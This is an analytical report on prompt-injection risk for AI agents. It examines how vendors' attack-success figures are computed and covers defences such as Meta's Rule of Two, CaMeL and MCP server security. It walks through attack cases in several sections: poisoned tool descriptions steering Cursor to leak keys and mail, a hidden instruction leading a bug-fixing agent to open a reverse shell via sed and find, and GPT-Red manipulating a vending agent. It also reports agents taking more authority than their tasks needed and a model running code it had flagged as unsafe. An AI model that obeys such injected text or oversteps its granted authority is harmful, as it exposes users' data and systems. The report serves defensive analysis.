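The formula overshoots because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt had a 14.5% chance of success in six of the 28 scenarios and no chance in the other 22. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 3.1%, as in the test. After 15 attempts, an attacker would have a 90% chance of success in each of the six scenarios and still none in the others, which averages to 19%. The six scenarios and the 14.5% are invented, but the resulting averages are fairly close to both published figures.

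Opus 5's computer-use results are an extreme case of this unevenness. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%. The published average of 0.54% therefore does not describe any of the scenarios. If a customer's agent resembled the vulnerable scenario, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Probes would reduce this to about 66%.

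Differences between scenarios also explain why success rates in older results rose more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. If the attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate for one attempt would rise to 38% after 10 and 99% after 100.

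The sales firm would be wrong to take comfort from the lower totals, because an average cannot show whether its assistant resembles a weak scenario. A provider could help by publishing the number of successful attacks in each scenario, with enough detail for customers to recognise their own setup.

Anthropic argues that its tests deliberately favor the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. This argument is reasonable when the target is a single firm. But Anthropic also points out that an attacker can put one hidden instruction on a public web page and reach every agent that reads it. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% on the Gray Swan benchmark, a page that 10,000 agents visited would hijack 20 of them on average. If all 10,000 had nearly the same setup, the number could be close to zero or close to 10,000, depending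 on whether the instruction's wording worked on that setup.

### What zero successes prove

With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in a test of 129 environments. That test is too small to establish that the attack success rate is zero, or even very close to it, though The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on this result.

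To find out how high the true rate could be, suppose a share p of all such environments were vulnerable. The chance that 129 randomly chosen ones would all hold is (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

If one environment in 43 were vulnerable, a test of this size would still find nothing one time in twenty. That rate, 2.3%, is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence, which can be estimated by dividing 3 by the number of trials. To claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 environments without a successful attack.

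The environment is a safer unit to count than the attempt. Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment, and dividing 3 by 1,290 to claim a limit of 0.23% would require those attempts to be independent. The results without safeguards, where 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, suggest that they are not. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 40 of the 129 environments would have had at least one success. Only 11 did, and in those roughly four attempts in ten worked.

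Small differences between vulnerability rates near zero mean little. Opus 4.8 with auto mode was vulnerable in one environment out of 129, so the true share of vulnerable environments could be as high as about 3.6%. The test cannot distinguish the two models with those safeguards on, although the difference is large without them. For computer use, Opus 5 failed in one scenario out of 14, so the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 30%.

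These limits also assume that the tested environments are a random sample of those in which the customer will use the model, which they are not. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, built the attacks to succeed, so most ordinary web pages should be far less dangerous. But an attacker may invent a technique that none of the 129 environments contains, and the 2.3% limit does not apply to that.

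### Attackers who learn

New attack techniques have overturned good test results before. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic cites the paper when warning that testing against a fixed collection of known attacks can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist those attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

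The company's own tests have since confirmed this. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported success rates for browser attacks of 8.0% against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. On a later version of that automated test, the rate for Opus 4.8 was near zero. Anthropic then hired professional red-teamers to find new attacks in more complex web environments, and the rate against the same model without safeguards was 31.5%.

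Something similar happened with coding. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 had failed in a constrained coding environment. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could not find successful attacks against Anthropic's later models either. But a stronger version of Shade, which Anthropic and Gray Swan trained against older Claude models, succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. In the same test, Mythos Preview withstood all attempts when it used extended thinking.

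OpenAI went further by training a model whose main purpose is to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training this attacker alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. In a copy of a Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, none of which had appeared in its training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

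GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. The attacks worked on the real machine. GPT-Red lowered the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. An outside attacker would have to build such a simulation without OpenAI's help, but could do so for any widely available product. This weakens the argument that real attackers cannot practise on their target.

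Training against such an attacker appears to make models more resistant. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and by its own measurements the share of GPT-Red's indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. However, OpenAI measured this with the same attacker it uses in training. For its jailbreak tests of Astra, it used a second attacker that it had kept out of training, but it doesn't describe doing the same for injection. The Gray Swan result of 8.5% within 15 attempts is a better guide to how well the model resists attacks from other sources. TechRepublic also notes that independent testing is still needed to show how well OpenAI's results carry over to other applications.

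A provider that calls an attacker "adaptive" should specify which model the attacker adapted to, because the term can mean several things. According to Anthropic, red-teamers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and the company then replayed them against the other models. VentureBeat nevertheless described the attacks on Opus 4.8 as coming from an attacker who adapted in real time. The browser figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are the same in the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 system cards, so Opus 5 probably faced the same attacks, developed two versions earlier. The attacker in the coding tests had also learned on earlier models.

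A live contest is a more direct test. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long contest in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking the current models without knowing which was which. The contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when Anthropic published the card.

Both companies also retire tests once their models score nearly perfectly on them. OpenAI dropped its connector test with Astra, and Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark with Sonnet 5. This is sensible for measuring progress, but it means that a near-perfect score may be a sign that the test has become too easy. Customers should be especially careful with scores that a provider no longer reports for its newer models.

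### Product figures and API customers

Suppose the sales firm reads that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed 0.5% of the time and builds its assistant on that model through the API. VentureBeat warns that this figure comes from Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, and that the model doesn't come with their safeguards when used through the API. This fits the system cards, in which Anthropic describes probes and auto mode as product features.

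The firm expected ten hostile emails a year and assumed that half of the obeyed instructions would do harm. If the browser rates applied to its emails, the product figure would give

10 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.025

harmful events a year, or one in 40 years. The figure without safeguards would give

10 × 0.315 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6

which is more than one every eight months. Nobody has lied to the firm, but its estimate is too low by a factor of 63.

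Newer models still show a gap between results with and without safeguards, though its size varies. Without safeguards, Opus 5 was vulnerable in 11 browser environments and Mythos 5 in 71. With auto mode, neither was vulnerable in any. The two therefore look equally safe if compared only by their product figures. If the firm uses the API, its choice between them could matter more than anything else it does about injection.

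The firm could not easily close the gap itself. Anthropic describes its probes as detectors trained on the model's internal representations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. API customers normally receive only text, so they cannot build the same kind of probe. They could add their own classifier to check outgoing tool calls, but they would have to test it themselves, because Anthropic's results apply only to its own classifier.

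Anthropic says that auto mode's two layers fail independently because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. Checking at different points makes a shared weakness less likely. But the card gives only the combined result for the browser, so a customer cannot verify the independence or work out how much protection each layer would provide alone.

For the figures without safeguards, Anthropic switched off the extra protections but still ran the browser test in Claude Cowork's harness, so the figures don't exactly represent an API customer's setup.

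### What the evidence allows

For a customer who builds a browser agent on the API, Anthropic could defend the following claim:

> Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, we tested it in our Cowork harness with extended thinking and no added safeguards. We made ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments, using attacks that professional red-teamers had written for them. Attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts and at least once in 11 environments, but we have not tested your agent.

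The claim describes a completed test, so a later attack can make the test less relevant but cannot make the claim false. The customer can see that auto mode was off, results were counted by both attempt and environment, and the harness was someone else's. For the claim to be usable in a safety case, Anthropic would need to add the remaining entries of an interface document, such as an expiry date.

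Anthropic could not defend the claim that Opus 5 is immune to injection in the browser. The model's clean result with auto mode is compatible with a vulnerability in up to 2.3% of similar environments. The near-zero result for Opus 4.8 on the older browser test also shows that such a number may mean little once someone writes better attacks.

The provider also could not honestly tell API customers that their agents will be as resistant as Claude Cowork. The claim would be unsupported even if a customer copied Cowork's instructions word for word, because the customer's agent would still lack the probes and the classifier.

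A low attack success rate also gives a provider no basis for promising that injection will rarely harm a customer, because the provider cannot see the customer's permissions. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real deployment.

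## What must the deployer show?

A model provider can measure how often its model obeys injected instructions, but not what could happen inside a customer's business when it does. The sales firm knows that its assistant reads strangers' email, queries the customer database and sends mail. So only the firm can say which untrusted content reaches the assistant, which actions it can take without approval, and how much harm the worst instruction would do if the model obeyed it.

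OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines three terms for these claims. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, do or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm the controls would fail to prevent. Its maximum completed effect is the worst result it could cause before a person or a separate check must decide again. OpenAI also says that the deployer remains responsible for the outcome. That view suits OpenAI, which sells models, but the terms are useful whoever is responsible.

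An approval step may limit an agent less than it seems to. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send one alone, but it has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. If the sales assistant could also open web pages, an injected instruction could make it open a page on the attacker's site with customer names in the address.

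### Evidence for the deployer's claims

Suppose the firm has tightened the assistant's permissions since the theft. Its claims might look like this, with invented entries:

| Claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text reaches the assistant only through the inbox and the database field that the website's contact form fills in | A list of everything the harness passes to the model, and of who can write to each source | A salesperson connects a shared calendar |
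| Without approval, the assistant can only look up the sender's own record and save a draft | An inventory of tools and credentials, and a test that calls every tool directly with the assistant's credential | Someone issues a credential with bulk-export rights |
| The worst obeyed instruction would produce a misleading draft | A test that sends hostile tool calls to the harness as if the model had already obeyed | The harness accepts a forged sender address and fetches another customer's record |

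The direct tool calls matter because a list compiled from configuration files records only what the firm meant to allow.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses the method in the last row. It inserted malicious tool calls from the AgentDojo benchmark into an agent's run, so the outcome depended mainly on the limits outside the model. Some of these attacks failed even without limits, because the agent had not yet fetched the data they needed and AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal. A firm that copies the method should therefore count every forbidden call that gets through, whether or not the attack succeeds.

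The firm also needs to test how often its own configuration obeys hostile emails, because results from one setting may not hold in another. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but 9.0% on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks. The firm's tests have the same statistical limits as the provider's.

Logs are the evidence that the claims stay true in use. OpenAI recommends records that link each action and its effect to the agent, the task and the person who started the work. In the sales example, only the firm's harness has enough information to keep such a record.

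### What penetration testers found

Two commercial agents that IBM researchers attacked in 2025 would have failed on most of these points. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the two products, an assistant that fixes bugs in code hosted on GitHub and a platform where customers build their own agents. Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are, but both had gone through the development and review processes of proprietary software.

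The GitHub assistant reads a bug report and its comments after a developer tags the report. Anyone who could open a report could put instructions in it. The testers hid theirs in a link with no visible text, so the developer saw an ordinary report while the assistant read the raw text. The assistant could run only approved terminal commands, but two of them, *sed* and *find*, can launch other programs. The testers used this to open a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the machine. From there they could reach storage that held copies of other repositories.

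The product's developers had considered approval a sufficient safeguard, since they believed a user who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". They had also relied on the existing cloud monitoring, which did not flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The logs did not always include the agent's own steps.

The testers acted as a customer of the agent-building platform, so their attack did not require hidden instructions from a third party. They asked the model for code that would open a reverse shell. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let them run code without the model, and files left in one session could be visible in another.

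Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the February 2026 design of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It had more defences, including containers for running tools and lists of permitted users and actions. But its rules applied at several levels, with a complicated order of precedence, and an audit could miss a policy that was valid but not what the user intended. The main session also ran outside the container by default, so an injected instruction could in theory change the configuration and turn off the protections.

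SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* relays the security vendor Rein Security's account of a simpler gap in a retailer's shopping assistant. The chat window's filter limited conversations to shopping, but the ordinary search field had weaker filtering and let instructions through to the same assistant. Rein says it combined this gap with attacker-controlled web pages, which the assistant retrieved when comparing products, and eventually ran code on the system behind the assistant. Rein informed the retailer on 13 March 2026 and says the flaws were still unfixed on 16 July.

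Rein has a commercial interest in such findings, and outsiders cannot easily check this one because Rein withheld the retailer's name. The gap is still plausible. The retailer would have done well on a test of the chat window alone, and would have discovered the search field only by listing every route by which text reaches the model.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A deployer can make its claims easier to support by choosing a design in which less depends on the model. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

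- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but C is broader than his third property because it also covers changes to data, such as deleting customer records.

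Meta illustrates the rule with an attacker who tries to use an email assistant to steal the contents of an inbox. The deployer can let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. The sales firm's assistant needs both strangers' email and the customer database to do its job, so the firm would have to restrict outgoing mail and changes to records.

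A reviewer can check these restrictions without knowing the model's attack success rate. But the restrictions depend on judgements about whom to trust, and a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's hostile text. The definition of "session" also matters, because an assistant that stores notes could read an instruction in one session and act on it in another with different permissions. Meta does not claim that the rule covers everything. A user may confirm a warning without reading it, and an injected instruction can still make the agent give a false answer.

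### How CaMeL separates data from instructions

CaMeL, introduced by Google DeepMind in 2025, lets an agent keep all of Meta's properties but restricts how data moves between them. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model plans the work and reads only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools.

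Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs this code line by line. It attaches labels to each value that record where the value came from and who may read it.
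3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it came from an untrusted email.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter applies a policy written in ordinary code. If the recipient is not on a trusted list, it can stop and ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the whole program before anything opened the email. But the instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no defence against this. CaMeL adds labels and policies to address it. A deployer could then claim that no email can make the agent write to an unknown address without the user's consent, and cite the interpreter's code and the policy as evidence. The claim would hold even if the quarantined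 model followed every hostile instruction it read.

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who see too many approval requests may accept them all. CaMeL's interpreter can also have flaws. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that changes a variable only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it, so when the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked and its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high.

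The guarantee can also fail when a deployer connects several agents, even if each of them runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinator treated the result as untrusted data but pasted it into its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. That agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

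### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The privileged model plans without seeing what the tools return, so it makes mistakes that an ordinary agent could correct along the way. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 multi-step professional tasks with five models. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They configured no policies, so these figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

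Policies can cause a larger drop in task completion. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with policies off, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with another. With policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. The agent cannot complete some of the lost tasks under such policies. For example, if a user asks it to pay a bill according to a file, the payee has to come from untrusted data, which the policy forbids.

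*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, found a similar loss across all 97 of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. An adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of them, and the rival system completed 59. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Agents that operate a screen also lose much of their performance, because the planner has to anticipate every window and pop-up. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the design retained at most 57% of frontier models' performance. It kept attackers from adding steps, but a fake cookie notice could still lead the agent to click an advertisement, because closing cookie notices was already part of the plan.

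Several successors appeared in 2026, including RANDORI, Garby and colleagues' agent, which lets the planner declare in advance that specific untrusted data may be used in a sensitive action. It completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks came from the same case, in which the attacker replaced a payment file that the user had told the agent to follow. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are wide. However, RANDORI's interpreter has a machine-checked proof, which CaMeL lacks.

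Peters-Gill and colleagues designed Multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. It stopped every attack in their tests but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. Their program searches the plan's possible paths for one that breaks a written rule, such as

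AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step on every path". The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted data. If the search finds a violation, the planner receives the offending path and can try again. The program simplifies loops cautiously, so it may also reject some safe plans.

### Could a well-trained model make outside limits unnecessary?

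Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that nobody can train a model to keep its actions safe. Training works against harmful text, they say, because the harm is in the text itself. An action is different. A command to delete a user account is harmless or disastrous depending on who asked for it and what the user allowed. If auth(a) is the authority that an action uses and A the authority that the user granted, the action goes too far when

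auth(a) ⊄ A

The model does not see the granted authority, so the paper argues that it can learn only surface signs of danger. The paper cites an earlier study in which a model trained to reject injections deleted accounts in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as a product test, while the version without that training refused the example request. The paper concludes that a program outside the model should compare each action with the granted authority.

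The providers' results count against the strongest form of this argument. Even without safeguards, attacks in Anthropic's browser test succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar difference between older and newer OpenAI models on their own benchmark, where 36.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4.1 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of the harmless tasks, so it did not resist the attacks by refusing everything. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work.

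The premise that the model cannot see A is also too strong. A firm can instruct the assistant to look up only the sender's record, and the harness can label the email as coming from a stranger. The model may misjudge the label, as Ye and colleagues found, but training can make such mistakes less common.

Falling attack success rates don't answer the rest of Li and Zhao's case, because models also exceed their authority when nobody attacks them. In another study they cite, agents used only the authority they needed on under 15% of ordinary requests. The agents tended to choose broad tools over narrow ones, partly because narrow tools require more details, such as which folder to open. An injection test would not detect this, since the task succeeds and no attacker is involved.

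Li and Zhao go further and treat outside enforcement as a reason to remove the model's own defences. The sales firm would be unwise to do so, because limits on outgoing mail cannot catch a false price in a quotation the assistant is allowed to write. The only remaining protections against that are the model's resistance to injection and the chance that the salesperson notices the error.

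## What should vendors of tools and connectors vouch for?

The sales firm can test its connector before switching the assistant on, but the vendor may change the connector the next day. The firm's claim that its assistant can only look up the sender's own record therefore depends partly on the vendor. The vendor may be a large software company that sells access to its own database, or one programmer who published a connector to someone else's product and no longer maintains it.

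### How an MCP connection works

Many connectors use MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The vendor supplies the MCP server, which runs on the customer's machine or on the vendor's. The harness communicates with it through a component called the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, sets out the exchange:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language, and a schema that lists the inputs the tool accepts.
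2. The harness adds the descriptions to the text that the model reads.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs, and the client sends them to the server.
4. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the harness also adds to the model's text.

One tool in the sales connector might have the description "Returns the record of one customer, given an email address". The model uses this description to choose when and how to use the tool, so the description works as part of the prompt.

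An attacker can reach an agent through the server's code, its tool descriptions, or text that strangers wrote and the server passes on. The vendor controls the code and the descriptions, so it can vouch for both. It does not write the support tickets, web pages or contact-form messages that a connector returns. It can limit how much of this text gets through or label where it came from, but it cannot promise that the text contains no hostile instructions. Researchers have used such text to attack agents through GitHub's and Supabase's servers, even though both vendors were honest.

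### Poisoned descriptions

A dishonest vendor can use a tool's description to steal private data. *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025, describes a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description told the model to read private files on the user's computer, including login keys, and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. The code editor Cursor followed these instructions. It first asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the full input, so the user could not see the stolen key.

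In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server that again provided a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description included a false rule that all email had to go to a particular address. Cursor then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. The agent did not need to call the malicious tool, so a list of the tools it used would include only the trusted one. The email server's vendor could not have prevented this by vouching for all its own code.

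Invariant Labs also warned of "rug pulls", in which a server changes its description after the customer has approved it. It advised clients to pin the approved version, for instance by storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If the hash no longer matches, the client can block the tool until someone has read the new description. Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start, so someone has to read the first version too.

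These tests used models from early 2025, and newer ones may resist such crude instructions. But tool descriptions may be harder to defend against than strangers' emails, because a model can learn to ignore instructions in an email but has to follow a tool description to use the tool correctly.

### Malicious code behind an honest description

The package postmark-mcp could steal email without influencing the model. It let agents send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service, and was available on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. According to Koi Security, which reported the theft, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

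SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* explains that the publisher had copied a legitimate GitHub project of the same name. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and counts more than 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. The number of victims is unclear because one user can download a package many times and some downloads were of harmless versions.

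Several of the sales firm's precautions would have missed this attack. The added line did not change the tool descriptions, so their hashes would still have matched. The harness would have approved a message to a permitted recipient, and the server would have added the hidden copy afterwards. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have protected the firm, but only until it upgraded.

A digital signature would have helped only if the firm had checked that it was Postmark's. The attacker could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as 1.0.15, but could not have signed either as Postmark.

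### How common are flawed and malicious servers?

The largest count comes from *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of MCP's official public registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and used a program to search it for eight kinds of weakness. The program flagged 11.1% for at least one serious weakness. After checking a sample by hand and correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated the true share at about 7.6%. Most of these servers were open to the network without proper authentication.

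The census found no openly poisoned tool descriptions in the 14,353 servers, which suggests that the attack is rare in the registry. But the program recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories. Even if those were a random sample, as many as 0.07% of repositories could contain an openly poisoned description (3 divided by 4,238, at 95% confidence). Kraishan also points out that the program would miss disguised instructions. And a server that runs on the vendor's machine can send descriptions that differ from those in the published code.

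Ordinary programming flaws matter here too, because an injected instruction can exploit them through the model. Mohiuddin's *MCP Security Considerations* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not a standard, describes two assumptions that often fail. The agent's side relies on the server to limit what its tools can do, and the server relies on the agent's side to send vetted inputs. If a tool fetches any web address it receives, an attacker who controls the model's input could make it fetch an internal address that returns the company's cloud credentials. The draft therefore requires servers to treat every input from a model as untrusted.

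*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and confirmed 24 as MCP vulnerabilities by February 2026. Most were of critical or high severity, and many let an attacker run commands or reach files outside the permitted folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Neither study shows what share of all servers is vulnerable, because both started from already reported flaws.

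*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers instead. It confirmed 640 on the open internet and fully tested 414, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received entries in GitHub's advisory database. Publicly reachable servers may be run less carefully than those inside companies, so these results may not apply to a typical business connector.

A server can also help an attacker without having any flaw. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) looked for tools that take in outside content, read private data or send data out, three abilities that roughly match Willison's lethal trifecta. Of 1,360 servers, 370 had at least one such tool, but only two had all three kinds. An attacker therefore usually needs a customer who has connected several servers.

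### How often servers change

Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the registry had changed silently, keeping their names and identifiers while their meaning or destination changed. Most had reworded their general description, which is probably harmless in most cases. However, 370 had moved their network address to a different host. Kraishan believes that most of these moves were routine, but a customer who has already installed the server gets no notice and could not tell a routine move from a takeover.

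The registry does not record tool descriptions, so the census could not measure how often vendors change the text that matters most for injection. Among servers that changed anything, the median time to the first change was less than a day. A customer who reviews a server only at installation may soon be using a version they have not reviewed.

### What the specification requires

The MCP specification uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. Servers MUST validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise tool outputs. Clients SHOULD ask the user before sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, check results before the model reads them and keep a log. A person SHOULD also always be able to refuse a tool call. Cursor's shortened confirmation window would therefore go against the current recommendations without breaking a requirement.

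Most of the server's duties are realistic, but no vendor can fully sanitise text against injection, since a hostile instruction may be an ordinary English sentence. A vendor can, however, limit where sentences can appear. MCP lets a server declare an output schema, which divides the result into named fields of fixed types. An order total that must be a number cannot contain an instruction, and although a comment field still can, the client can treat that field as untrusted.

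The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard way to mark text as written by a stranger. Tool results can include their intended audience, priority and last modification date, but not their author. Employees of GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity after finding they needed them in their own products, but MCP's working group lists the proposal as a draft. The group also considers it an open question whether results, as opposed to tools, should have such labels.

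Vendors can already label a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", which means that it deals with outside parties. Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) explain on the project's blog that these labels are only hints. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files, so clients must distrust labels unless they trust the server. Labels from a trustworthy vendor are useful. For example, the sales firm's client could require approval for outgoing mail as soon as an open-world tool has returned something.

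The rules on changes to tools are weaker. A server that supports notices SHOULD notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes. The notice contains no details of the change, so the client has to request the list again and compare it with the old one. Tool definitions have no standard field for a version number or a signature.

The July revision also gave vendors more to check. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the protocol no longer keeps sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to send back later. The security company Akamai says this ends one way of hijacking sessions but leaves developers to build their own secure way of tracking information between calls. An attacker might get the model to send another customer's identifier. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation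 body that now hosts MCP, says the server must check on every call that the caller owns what it asks for. A vendor can test that its server makes this check and guarantee that it does.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, published a paper on MCP security in March, before this revision. The paper distinguishes familiar threats that AI and MCP make worse from new kinds of attack, and proposes defences against both. It covers the supply chain of servers and tools as well as identity and access management, so it treats MCP security as a matter for others besides the protocol's designers.

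### What a listing shows

Anyone can publish a server in the official registry. Kraishan says that MCP largely lacks the signing, proof of origin and automated malware review that older software libraries have developed. The sales firm can use a listing to find a server, but the listing gives it little reason to trust the vendor.

Other catalogues may not be stricter. MCPProxy (2026), whose maker sells or promotes a security layer for MCP, reports that nine of eleven marketplaces accepted poisoned test submissions. Scanners can catch some bad servers. *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), for example, presents Invariant Labs' scanner for poisoned and changed descriptions. But *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), a study in which researchers built malicious servers, found that the scanners then available did not protect sufficiently against them.

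Popularity is not a good substitute for review. Kraishan found no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code. Servers in the most popular tenth did somewhat better than the rest, but 7.5% of them still had an apparent serious weakness.

A deployer that relies on a directory, even one run by the maker of its assistant, should ask whether reviewers read the tool descriptions, test the running server and repeat the review after every change. Reviewers who checked postmark-mcp only when it was listed would have approved any version before 1.0.16.

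### A dispute about who should check inputs

When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the client starts it by running a command from a settings file. Ox Security objected in 2026 that untrusted input could reach this command unchecked. Tom's Hardware traces this to a design choice in the official software kits, which passes the exposure on to everyone who builds with them. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, on the newsletter bdtechtalks, reports that the AI in the code editor Windsurf could propose adding a dangerous command to the settings file. The editor would then save the change and run the command without asking. An injected instruction that led the AI to propose such a change could give an attacker control of the developer's computer.

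Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". Ox says Anthropic considered developers responsible for checking inputs, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record. Microsoft also described the behaviour as intended. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, said explicitly that application authors are responsible for validating inputs.

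The maintainers' position has some merit, because a function that starts programs has to run commands, and often only the application can trace where a command came from. Model Context Protocol's security policy covers flaws in the specification and the official kits, but it lists intended behaviours that the project does not count as vulnerabilities, including some attacks between a client and a server on the same machine.

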